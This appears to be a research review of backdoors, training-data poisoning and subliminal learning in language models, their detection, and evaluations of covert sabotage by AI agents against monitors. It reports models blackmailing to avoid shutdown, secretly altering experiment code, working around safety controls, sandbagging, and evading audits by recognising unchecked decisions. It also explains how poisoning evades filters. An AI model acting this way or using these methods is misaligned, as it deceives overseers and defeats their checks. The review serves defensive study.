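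The same paper describes probes that read a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. In deliberately backdoored models, the probes distinguished these cases from normal ones almost perfectly, even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. Such probes can detect a backdoor when it is triggered, even if nobody could have found it beforehand.

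Overseers have to look for the right signal, however. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter model that switches from English to French after a short Latin phrase. Through much of the network, probes for language still classified the text as English, because the trigger's effect travelled separately from the model's usual representation of language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in similar models, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch. An overseer who found such a feature could use it to detect triggered prompts, but turning it off might leave the backdoor working.

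A detector that works on ordinary backdoors may also fail against an attacker who prepares for it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovered part of the trigger from the weights alone for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models. When the attacker adapted to the method, it recovered the trigger in none of 16 models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The weights of at least eight of those models still contained signs of the trigger, so a better test might find it.

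## Does poisoned training data have to be conspicuous to work?

An attacker who can only plant examples in the training data usually can't create a provably undetectable backdoor, and the developer can inspect both the data and the resulting model. Data poisoning is therefore a promising place to look for a tradeoff between covertness and effectiveness. An attacker who plants more examples, or more blatant ones, should get a stronger effect but also leave more evidence for the developer to find. Experiments on image classifiers mostly fit this expectation, but some experiments on language models don't.

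### More poison leaves more to find

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, trained image classifiers on data in which some pictures carried a small patch and a false label. A classifier that learns the connection gives the attacker's chosen label to any picture with the patch. They measured three properties of an attack:

- Effectiveness is the share of patched test pictures to which the model gives the attacker's label.
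- Detectability is the probability that a detector finds a poisoned model more suspicious than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector has the model and a small set of trusted pictures, but not the training data.
- Robustness is the effectiveness that remains after the developer tries to repair the model with trusted pictures, at a cost of no more than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

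They varied the number of poisoned pictures in two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (50,000 small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (1.23 million pictures in a thousand classes):

| Dataset | Poisoned pictures | Effectiveness before repair | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

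On both datasets, more poison made the attack more effective but also easier to detect. The tradeoff was much worse for the attacker on ImageNet. When detection was barely better than guessing, the attack worked 69% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 3% of the time on ImageNet.

Attackers fare worse if the developer repairs every model as a precaution. Repairing a CIFAR-10 model whose training data included ten poisoned pictures lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with nearly two for a model with 2,000. An attacker who wants the backdoor to survive therefore has to plant more pictures than it takes to create it. With trusted pictures amounting to 2.5% of the training data, the repair cut the effectiveness of all six published attacks to 5% or less on both datasets. A seventh attack, which Lukas and Kerschbaum designed to resist the repair, still worked at least 35% of the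 time but was easy to detect. On CLIP, a larger model that links pictures with text, most backdoors survived the repair, but the detector found them reliably. None of the poisoning attacks was both resistant to repair and hard to detect.

The measurements support the tradeoff less neatly than this summary suggests. On CIFAR-10, detectability stopped rising much once the attack worked nearly every time, so more poison could add robustness at little extra risk from this detector. The relationship between detectability and success also varied between attacks. Two attacks on CIFAR-10 had the same detectability, 0.65, but the one that blended its trigger into the whole picture worked 94% of the time, while the one that slightly warped the picture worked 29% of the time. On ImageNet, one attack worked 46% of the time at a detectability of only 0.55, though the repair removed it. Lukas and Kerschbaum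 systematically varied only the amount of poison, and each robustness figure for the six attacks comes from a single run.

An attacker who controlled the weights mostly avoided the tradeoff. On the same two datasets, this attacker's backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, with a detectability of 0.66 or less. The repair method searches for a clean model close to the suspect one. It assumes that the attacker chose what the model learned but did not control where training stored it, which is false when the attacker sets the weights directly.

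### How faint a trigger can be

An attacker can also try to hide each poisoned example by making the trigger fainter. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, calculated how faint the trigger can be while still working. In their theory, the attacker takes a fixed share of the training inputs, shifts them all by the same amount in the same direction, and relabels them. The attack counts as successful if, as the training data grows, the model's errors on both ordinary and triggered inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's would.

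If ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction, the shift has to exceed a minimum size for the attack to work. The minimum grows with the number of training examples n, but only as √(ln n), so going from a thousand examples to a million raises it by about 40%. The attacker does best with a shift in the direction in which ordinary inputs vary least. If they don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift in that direction works. Pictures come close to this case because most combinations of pixels never occur in them, which may explain why triggers invisible to people can succeed.

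A trigger of this kind can fool people and weak detectors, but not the best possible detector. Ordinary pictures never lie in the direction that the attacker uses, so the total variation distance between triggered and ordinary pictures is 1, and a detector that checked that direction would catch every triggered picture without a false alarm. In this theory, the trigger works because it moves inputs to where ordinary ones are rare.

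Wang and colleagues left open what happens as the poisoned share shrinks towards zero. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, answer this for a very simple model. They calculate a budget curve, the weakest trigger that achieves a given success rate at each poisoned share. Their model gives an input x the score

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

and the sign of the score decides between two classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class, adds a trigger of strength α to those inputs and gives them the other class's label.

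If β is fixed at zero, the model is linear. The poisoned examples shift the weights w against the trigger by an amount proportional to πα, since more examples and stronger triggers both increase the shift. A new input with the trigger lies a distance α along the same direction, so its score changes by an amount proportional to πα × α, or πα². To keep the change in score constant while π falls by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger ten times stronger.

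When a model learns features, training can also align u with the trigger, so that the squared term detects it. The poisoned examples then change β by an amount proportional to πα². The trigger adds roughly α² to the squared feature, so the score moves in proportion to πα⁴. If π is cut by a factor of 100, the trigger now has to be only about 3.2 times stronger to move the score by the same amount, because 3.2⁴ is about 100.

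The difference becomes large when poison is rare. Suppose a clean model would be 93% accurate and the attacker wants to succeed 90% of the time. Seddik and Seddik's formulas for small poisoned shares give these trigger strengths, in units of the ordinary variation within a class:

| Poisoned share of the class | Linear model | Model that learns features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
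| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

An auditor who relied on the linear calculation would overestimate how strong triggers need to be at the lowest share by a factor of about forty. The auditor wouldn't notice the poisoning from ordinary accuracy either, because accuracy changes only in proportion to π².

The calculation assumes that u points in exactly the right direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. They confirmed the two exponents on artificial data with the same averages and covariances as pairs of image classes. They also trained a full neural network on image datasets, with either frozen or learned features, and the one that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every share of poisoned data they tried. There is still a tradeoff, since rarer poison needs a stronger trigger, but the required strength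 rises much more slowly when the network learns features.

### A few hundred documents

In language models, the trigger may not have to get stronger at all. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents to the training data that contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 of these documents and failed with 100.

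Larger models train on more text, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest's. Seddik and Seddik offer their theory as a mechanism for this result, but the theory can explain only part of it. Their budget curve requires a trigger about 2.2 times stronger when the share falls this much, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up the difference.

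In fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of refusing harmful requests, along with poisoned examples of complying after a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

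The gibberish documents were blatant but very rare, making up about one part in 620,000 of the largest model's training text by length. If other documents were about as long, someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have had only a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Reviewers would miss the poison because they would read too few documents, but a program that scanned every document could easily flag text that turns into random tokens.

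False alarms also matter less when filtering training data than when monitoring an AI agent, because the developer can delete a suspicious document without investigating it. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would delete only 0.1% of the clean documents. It also wouldn't have to catch every poisoned document, since removing 60% of the 250 would leave 100, too few for the attack to work in these experiments. An attacker who expected the filter could plant more documents or write less obvious ones, so the filter would make the attack harder but wouldn't rule it out.

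These results cover simple behaviours: producing gibberish, switching from English to German, and complying with requests the model would otherwise refuse. Souly and colleagues don't know whether a complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in a particular setting, would require more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the rate depended on how the poisoned examples had been distributed during training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant.

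Filters that look for groups of unusual examples can also fail on realistic data. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested one such filter on pictures of handwritten digits, some of them poisoned with a patch. The filter caught 61.8% of the poisoned pictures when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but only 0.1%, the same as its false alarm rate, when the largest class was 200 times the size. The imbalance also helped the attacker directly, because the same number of poisoned pictures produced a more effective backdoor when they were falsely labeled as the largest class.

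Lin and colleagues propose a filter that examines pictures one at a time. The developer briefly trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to each picture and measures how much the model's prediction changes. A strong trigger dominates the prediction, so predictions for poisoned pictures tend to change less than those for clean ones. A trigger that noise easily disrupted might escape the filter, but it would probably also work less reliably. The filter therefore creates a tradeoff between effectiveness and covertness for triggers of this type. The developer needs some trusted pictures to set the threshold, and the filter can work only if the preliminary model has already learned the backdoor.

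### When clean data strengthen the poison

That last requirement can fail, because poison may have no effect until the developer mixes it with clean data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only the replies made up entirely of numbers, so none contained German. A fresh copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't.

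Extra training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced German at most 4% of the time. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the rate of German was zero with no poisoned lists, 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and zero again when all of them were.

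Their explanation is that the poisoned lists are ambiguous. Every list contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model could connect the German habit with either. Training favours the task, because the task affects far more of the text than a single name does and needs only a small adjustment to account for the habit. Ordinary questions don't involve continuing lists of numbers, so the habit never appears. Clean lists contain the same task without the habit, so the name becomes the better explanation.

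A regression model turns this into a formula for the share of the trait that appears when a question contains the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)).

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. Training tends to keep a model close to its original behaviour, as if it had also seen a imaginary examples of the task alone and c of the trigger alone, none of them showing the trait. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500, which gives these results:

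| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity q | Trait shown after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 50 | 100,000 | 1 | 3% |

The similarity between 76% and the measured 72% means little, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. The pattern of results is a better test of the formula. Replacing the clean lists with general instructions and answers reduced the German rate to zero, and with 100,000 clean lists the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the habit. But the formula predicts that poisoned lists alone can never work, and a second model, Gemma, learned the habit from 50,000 or more of them without any clean ones. The formula also doesn't explain why the effect disappeared when the researchers used a simpler training algorithm.

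The effect also occurs without hidden signals in numbers. The poison in a small image classifier's training data was 500 patched pictures of the digits 0 to 4, all labelled 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched pictures of other digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised this share to 60.5%, while adding as many clean pictures of the other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

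A third experiment used examples of a model gaming the test of its work, each with an instruction to care only about passing. After training on these examples alone, a language model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples with an ordinary instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 15.7% under the instruction to care only about passing, but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary instruction.

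In the German experiment, diluting the poisoned examples from 100% of the training data to less than 5% made them far more effective, even though an overseer reading random examples would find them less often. This is the opposite of what a tradeoff between concealment and effectiveness predicts. It also means that training on a suspect dataset alone is an unreliable test, since the same examples can pass it and still create a backdoor once the developer adds them to the rest of the training data.

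However, Clarke and colleagues didn't measure detectability, and the contrast that taught the model could also help an overseer. Michael appeared in every poisoned prompt and in none of the clean ones. An overseer who compared Michael's lists with everyone else's would have the kind of baseline that detection theory requires. The attacker can't remove this clue, because the effect vanished in all nine settings where the researchers deleted the names. But the overseer would have to think of sorting the data by name, out of all the possible ways to sort it. The experiments also used small models, and nearly all the language experiments trained only a small set of added weights.

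### Harmful data with harmless content

An overseer who did compare the lists would see only slightly different numbers. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait by training on data written by a "teacher" model, even though the data has no apparent connection to the trait.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, tested whether a teacher model can pass on a preference by paraphrasing sentences whose meaning it can't choose. They told the teacher that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase a thousand sentences on other subjects. An automated judge discarded any paraphrase that didn't closely preserve the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, students trained on the remaining paraphrases named it as their favourite 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher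 did. For eagles, the difference was 11 points.

The training data could even contradict the trait. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. The researchers found a softened or reversed insult in only 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases, but nobody has checked them by hand at scale, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. The effect was also strong for only two of the five animals.

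Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the signal comes from accidental connections in the model's weights. Telling a teacher model to love owls changes its internal activity, which happens to make some numbers slightly more likely, even though those numbers have no meaningful link to owls. A student model that starts from the same weights has the same connections, so learning to produce the numbers also moves it towards loving owls.

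To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. If the effect depends on accidental connections rather than meaningful ones, noise should strengthen it instead of weakening it. The effect grew by a factor of 1.9 in one model and 1.3 in another. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove that accidental connections are the main cause in an ordinary model.

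If the explanation is right, even a strict filter will miss the signal if it judges only what the data mean. But the teacher and student generally have to start from the same weights, which an outsider who writes web pages would usually find hard to arrange. A developer who trains a new model on the output of a closely related model creates the right conditions without any attacker. Gisler and colleagues note that misaligned teachers have already passed on misalignment through lists of numbers. Anthropic argues that a model would have to make each poisoned example subtle enough not to incriminate it. That argument is less reassuring when the successor shares the model's starting weights, because a teacher can transmit a trait this way without trying to.

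### Finding the responsible data

Subliminal data differ statistically from clean data. An overseer with access to the biased teacher and a comparable unbiased one could look for places where the two would have written different tokens. Masking these "divergence tokens" during training largely prevents the trait from spreading. But an overseer who doesn't know what trait to suspect may have no suitable teacher for comparison.

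Data attribution, which does not need a second teacher, estimates how much each training example pushes a model towards a chosen behaviour. The basic method compares the weight change an example would cause with the weight change that would make the behaviour more likely. If the two overlap heavily, the example is a likely cause of the behaviour. More elaborate methods also account for how sensitive the model is to weight changes in different directions.

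In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on animal preferences in three models. They ranked the data, trained one student on the top tenth and another on the bottom tenth, and compared the students' preferences. A score of 0 means the ranking made no difference, and 1 means the gap between the two students was as large as the effect of training on the full dataset.

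EK-FAC, the most consistent method, scored between 0.25 and 1.30 when it ranked individual tokens. It was much less reliable at ranking whole examples, and in three of the nine combinations of model and animal its score was indistinguishable from zero. Averaging over an example may hide a signal found in only a few scattered tokens. Results also varied for no apparent reason. In one model, EK-FAC separated the data well when the preference was for dogs but poorly when it was for elephants. Weckbecker and colleagues conclude that attribution can find the responsible data in some settings but isn't dependable.

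Attribution also starts from a known behaviour, which an overseer worried about a hidden trait usually doesn't have. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called STIFLE that can reveal an unknown trait. One teacher model writes several datasets for different tasks, and the overseer trains a separate copy of the same model on each. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights by a similar amount every time, while the skills for each task should change them by varying amounts.

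Suppose four training runs move the weights by 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6, 1 and 7 in the direction of some skill. The average movement is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the average alone would point mostly toward the skill. STIFLE in effect divides each average by the variance across runs, which is 0.005 for the trait and 6.5 for the skill. The result is 200 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill.

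Egan and colleagues estimated the trait's direction from nine of ten tasks and removed it from the model trained on the tenth. The model lost its animal preference but still performed its task. When they greatly amplified the direction instead, the model mentioned the animal when asked unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. An overseer could therefore discover the trait without guessing it in advance.

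STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. The method also assumes that the trait appears consistently across the datasets and isn't needed for the tasks. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that spreads erratically is less dangerous because the student won't reliably inherit it. That argument is weaker for backdoors, which an attacker wants to appear only in particular circumstances. Egan and colleagues haven't tested STIFLE on traits that depend on a trigger.

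### What remains in the trained model

Even if nothing in the data looks wrong, the attack works only if training changes the model. That change is easiest to look for in the model's behaviour. Anyone who asks a student model about its favourite animal can discover an unconditional preference for owls. The German habit is harder to find because it never appeared when test questions mentioned other names or no name.

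A conditional trait can sometimes appear in response to an instruction that only resembles the one it was trained on. In the experiment on gaming tests, Clarke and colleagues tried an instruction that resembled the one in the poisoned examples but didn't mention the bad behaviour. The model's answers were misaligned about 10% of the time, compared with 5% before training. An evaluator who tried similar instructions might notice the increase, but would need hundreds of answers to confirm a difference this small.

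The weights and internal activity can hold clearer evidence, but this seems to depend on how the teacher acquired the trait. Hadley and Gultepe gave some teachers an animal preference through written instructions and others by adding a fixed vector to their internal activity, which is called steering. Students of the steered teachers developed a similar vector at the same layer of the network. In a student that had learned to love cats, the researchers found that this vector made the word "cats" more likely. Students of the instructed teachers showed no such vector, even though their preferences were often as strong or stronger.

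The original model's reaction to the data, before any training, revealed less. Its internal activity while reading the lists showed no sign of the animal. Hadley and Gultepe also calculated how that activity would have to change for the model to predict the lists better. These changes pointed towards the animal when the teacher was steered, but the signal was weak in one of the two models. They could recognise it only because they already had a vector for each candidate animal. They found nothing when the teacher was instructed instead. The animal can therefore be easier to detect in the trained student than in its training data.

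Hadley and Gultepe also describe work by Minder and colleagues, who compared models' internal activity before and after training on narrow datasets, including subliminal data, and found that the training left readable traces in the difference. This comparison requires a copy of the model from before the poisoning, which developers have when the poison arrives in fine-tuning. If the poison was scattered through the text the model was first trained on, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments, there is no clean version of the finished model to compare it with.

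## What have tests of covert sabotage by AI agents found?

Backdoors and poisoned data change a model before anyone uses it, but an AI agent could also do harm through the work it is given. Anthropic's risk reports rely partly on tests of how well agents could hide such harm. In the main test, SHADE-Arena, researchers give an agent an ordinary main task, a harmful side task and the tools to do both. The main task might be to fix a program, and the side task to weaken one of its security checks. A second model, the monitor, then reads the transcript and rates how suspicious it looks.

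When Anthropic ran 14 models through SHADE-Arena, it counted a run as a success only if the agent finished both tasks and escaped detection. No model succeeded in more than 30% of runs, and most succeeded in less than 10%. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic used a looser definition. The agent had to finish only the side task and receive a suspicion score below 30 out of 100 from the monitor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic chose this threshold to keep the false alarm rate below 1%.

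### The rates from 2025 to 2026

The figures below come from the pilot report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), and the April update in which Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview.

| Date | Model | Conditions | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Monitor reads the reasoning | 11% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Monitor reads the reasoning | 0% |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | No separate reasoning | 17% |
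| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Private notes the monitor can't read | 26% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Monitor reads the reasoning | 18% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No separate reasoning | 16% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts with long reasoning | about 3.8% |

The April figure covers only transcripts with long reasoning, so it isn't directly comparable with February's higher figure. Earlier models had succeeded on such transcripts about 0% of the time, so Anthropic treats 3.8% as a modest but notable increase. On a second, unpublished test that Anthropic considers closer to its own everyday use, Mythos Preview scored slightly above or slightly below Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

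Opus 4's success rate rose from 17% to 26% when it could plan in private notes. But the rate fell to zero when the monitor could read its planning, because Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task even after clear instructions not to. Opus 4.6 did about equally well with monitored reasoning and with none, which suggests that much of the penalty came from Opus 4's failure to keep the side task out of its reasoning, and that later models have less of this problem. The near-zero rate for earlier models in April suggests that long reasoning still exposed them.

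By August 2026, Anthropic was claiming more broadly that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists the evidence from tests, where the models were poor at reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to act. Anthropic also said it was concerned that this claim might be wrong. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reported that the model was among the best the company had tested at finishing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as "weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor.

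Anthropic measured these rates itself. It shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) later reviewed a report on Opus 4.6 and added preliminary results from unreleased tests, along with its own estimate of how long a software task the model can handle, which it had not collected for the review.

Anthropic's comparisons between models mostly point upwards. They don't show whether newer models have become stealthier or just better at finishing side tasks.

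### One score, three different agents

The success rate in SHADE-Arena is a product of three numbers:

undetected success = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts finished × share of finished attempts not flagged.

Very different agents can therefore get the same score:

| Agent | Attempts the side task | Finishes if it tries | Flagged if it finishes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 100% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
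| Conspicuous | 100% | 100% | 95% | 5% |
| Selective | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |

The clumsy agent would become dangerous if it got better at its job, even if it learned nothing about hiding. The conspicuous agent does a lot of harm if nobody acts on the monitor's flags. The selective agent may be the most worrying because it attempts sabotage only when it is sure to get away with it.

None of these scores says anything about a tradeoff, because a side task is either finished or not, and every finished task counts equally.

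The ambiguity also affects what a low score implies. Anthropic argued in February that a model with a genuine hidden goal and about as much skill as Opus 4.6 showed would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". Whether that is true depends on what happened in the 82% of runs that did not succeed. If the monitor flagged all of them, an agent that tried ten times would have about a one in 28 million chance of escaping notice every time. But if the monitor flagged only 22% of runs, and in the other 60% the agent failed without looking suspicious, that chance would be about 8%. An agent that needed to succeed only once could also stop after its first success.

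Anthropic describes the test as weak evidence, with no human baseline and no clear threshold for concern. It adds that targeted training might have produced a higher rate.

### Tests that separate harm from detection

Anthropic's sandbagging test comes closer to measuring a tradeoff between hiding sabotage and making it effective. Anthropic asked models to do machine learning research badly on purpose, and measured how well they performed and how suspicious they looked to a weaker monitor. A version of Opus 4 trained to comply with harmful requests lowered its performance about as much as Sonnet 3.7 did. It looked slightly less suspicious than Sonnet 3.7, but that difference was within the margin of error.

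A change to the instructions that had made Sonnet 3.7's sabotage subtler didn't do the same for Opus 4, and it reduced the effect of Opus 4's sabotage almost to zero. Anthropic concluded that deliberate sabotage by Opus 4 would be either ineffective or suspicious often enough for the company to detect it. Opus 4's result is the clearest sign in Anthropic's tests of a tradeoff between subtlety and effectiveness, but it comes from a small set of tasks, prompts that researchers tuned by hand, and a model that is now well behind the best.

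Another test measures whether a model can misbehave rarely enough to avoid detection by spot checks. The model makes a long series of decisions, choosing a safe or a harmful output for each one with no memory of its earlier choices. It is told that the overseer will audit 10% of its outputs. It succeeds if it produces at least one harmful output and the audits catch none.

Here the tradeoff follows from simple probability. Suppose the model makes each harmful choice at random and can't tell which decisions the overseer will audit. If it averages 0.9 harmful choices per game, the audits catch it only 9% of the time, but it often does nothing harmful at all, and it wins about half its games. If it averages seven, it almost always does some harm, but the audits catch it half the time, so it again wins about half its games. The best possible balance wins about 70%, however long the series is.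 (The win rate is another joint score, since it can't distinguish the timid player from the reckless one.)

Opus 4 fell far short of 70%. Without written reasoning, it won 7.2% of games with 100 decisions and none of the longer ones. But in a version where the questions made it fairly obvious which decisions the overseer would audit, it won 75.3% of games with 5,000 decisions, compared with 6.3% for Sonnet 3.7. A model that can recognise when nobody is checking doesn't have to choose between doing harm and staying hidden. Here, the model could stay hidden because of a flaw in how the overseer chose which decisions to audit. Auditing ordinary-looking decisions at random would restore the tradeoff.

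Later results are hard to interpret. In February, Anthropic judged that its prompts had not drawn out what Opus 4.6 could do on this test and put no confidence in the scores. In a related test of Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked models to take an action with a small probability, such as 1%. In the harder versions, where the models had to find their own source of randomness, Mythos Preview typically reasoned that 1% is very low and never took the action. If a model treated sabotage the same way, it would go undetected but do no damage.

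A final test measures secrecy alone, so a lack of skill at some harmful task can't lower a model's score. Anthropic gave each model a password, told it never to reveal the password even in its reasoning, and had another model question it in 50 conversations. Opus 4.6 kept the secret best, but no model kept it reliably over long conversations.

### What a better test would vary

Researchers could ask the same agent, under the same monitor, for different amounts of harm, such as adding 1, 3 or 6 points to experimental scores. At each level they would report:

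- how often the agent tried, and how often it finished;
- how much harm it did, including in the runs that the monitor flagged;
- the detection rate, separately for finished and unfinished attempts;
- the false alarm rate on honest runs of the same task.

Tests would also need to vary how cautious the agent is, because one badly chosen prompt can make an agent do far less harm than it could at the same risk of detection. Prompting may not be enough to vary this. When Anthropic told Sonnet 3.7 to decide at each step whether attempting sabotage was worthwhile, the model almost never held back and its results didn't improve.

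Such a test would be expensive because it would need about 290 runs at each level of harm to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% detection rate from a 30% one at the usual significance level. Estimates of low success rates are even less precise. If an agent succeeded in 4 runs out of 100, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

In Anthropic's pilot report, a monitor based on Sonnet 3.7 caught 50% of a set of subtle attacks written by other models, at a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. At the same threshold, it caught 70% of a set of simpler attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute. This fits the idea that subtlety helps an attacker, but the two sets differed in other ways, and neither figure measures the damage the attacks would have done.

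A frontier from one test would also apply only to that test's monitor. In SHADE-Arena, the monitor reads every transcript. During the period the pilot report covers, Anthropic's automated supervisor for its coding agent ran on 10% of the agent's edits and commands, though each check covered everything the agent had done up to that point. The same behaviour would therefore have been harder to notice in practice than in the test.

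### Do more disruptive agents give themselves away?

Xie and colleagues planted one malicious agent in each team of language-model agents and concluded that subtler sabotage is less disruptive. The malicious agent would either insist on a second-best answer, shift the group to a different question, present false information as fact, or pad the discussion with unnecessary detail. They tried each strategy in teams with a coordinator, teams of equals and teams with a hierarchy, on six datasets that included general knowledge, arithmetic and programming.

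The detector questions the agents in stages, using a personality test and an interrogation technique, and tracks how they influence one another. An ordinary monitor would read the team's work instead.

The padding attack is a poor test of whether agents that are harder to detect must be less harmful. Xie and colleagues define it as an attack that greatly increases the resources a discussion uses while leaving the answer about as good as before, so its small effect on accuracy is part of its design.

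A tradeoff between hiding and effectiveness is more plausible for the agent that insists on a second-best answer. Each time it repeats its case, it gives a detector more evidence, just as a long series of doctored scores does. If so, the agent should become easier to detect the more it repeats itself, and researchers could check by having the same agent make its case once, twice or five times. Xie and colleagues compared different kinds of attack but did not vary the amount of any one kind.

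Four strategies are also too few to establish a general rule. They can be ranked in 24 ways, so the ranking by harm would match the ranking by detectability about one time in 24 by chance. Xie and colleagues found that the amount of disruption depended on how the team communicated, so a ranking by harm in one kind of team may not carry over to another. The pattern may well hold when an agent uses one strategy more aggressively, but these experiments provide little evidence that it holds across strategies.

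### What simulations can show

In all of these tests, researchers tell the model to cause harm, so the results show what it can do. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published case studies of what models do in simulated high-stakes work. They include the model that secretly changed the code of a lab's experiment, as well as models that helped users commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence later decisions, and coached whistleblowers. A year earlier, the company had reported that models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown.

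The covert code change shows that a model in an agent's position can alter work and conceal it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because a handful of chosen scenarios isn't a sample of ordinary work. Simulations that find no sabotage are also weak evidence about its frequency. If 300 realistic runs produced none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

One large advantage of simulations over real use is that researchers know the original code and the correct result, so they can measure harm even when a monitor misses it. In real use, developers mostly learn about the cases they catch. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety controls to finish a user's task during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored. That figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

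The main weakness of simulations is that the model may recognise them. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview can probably tell that its secret-task tests are tests. As thezvi objects, a model with strong covert abilities could use them to hide those abilities from its evaluators. Anthropic tried better prompts and a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests. Neither raised the success rate significantly, which makes it less likely that reluctance to do harm was holding the score down. But a model that deliberately underperformed for some other reason could have produced the same results.

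The tests may also understate what a model could do with a goal of its own. The prompt contains the instructions for the side task, and a model may be more likely to repeat a secret it has just read than one it acquired in training. Training a model to beat a monitor that reads its reasoning would instead make the tests overstate its ability. Anthropic suggests giving a model a hidden goal through training and measuring how well it keeps that goal secret during ordinary work, where nothing in the prompt would suggest a test.

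## What do other fields with hidden adversaries show?

Tests of AI agents have mostly produced single success rates, not measurements of how harm varies with detectability. Control engineers have calculated that relationship for attacks on power grids and factories. Economists have modeled how much an insider can earn while hiding among other traders, and scholars of covert operations have studied how secrecy hinders spies and hackers. If hiding always limits harm, the limit should appear in all three fields.

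### Attacks on a noisy system

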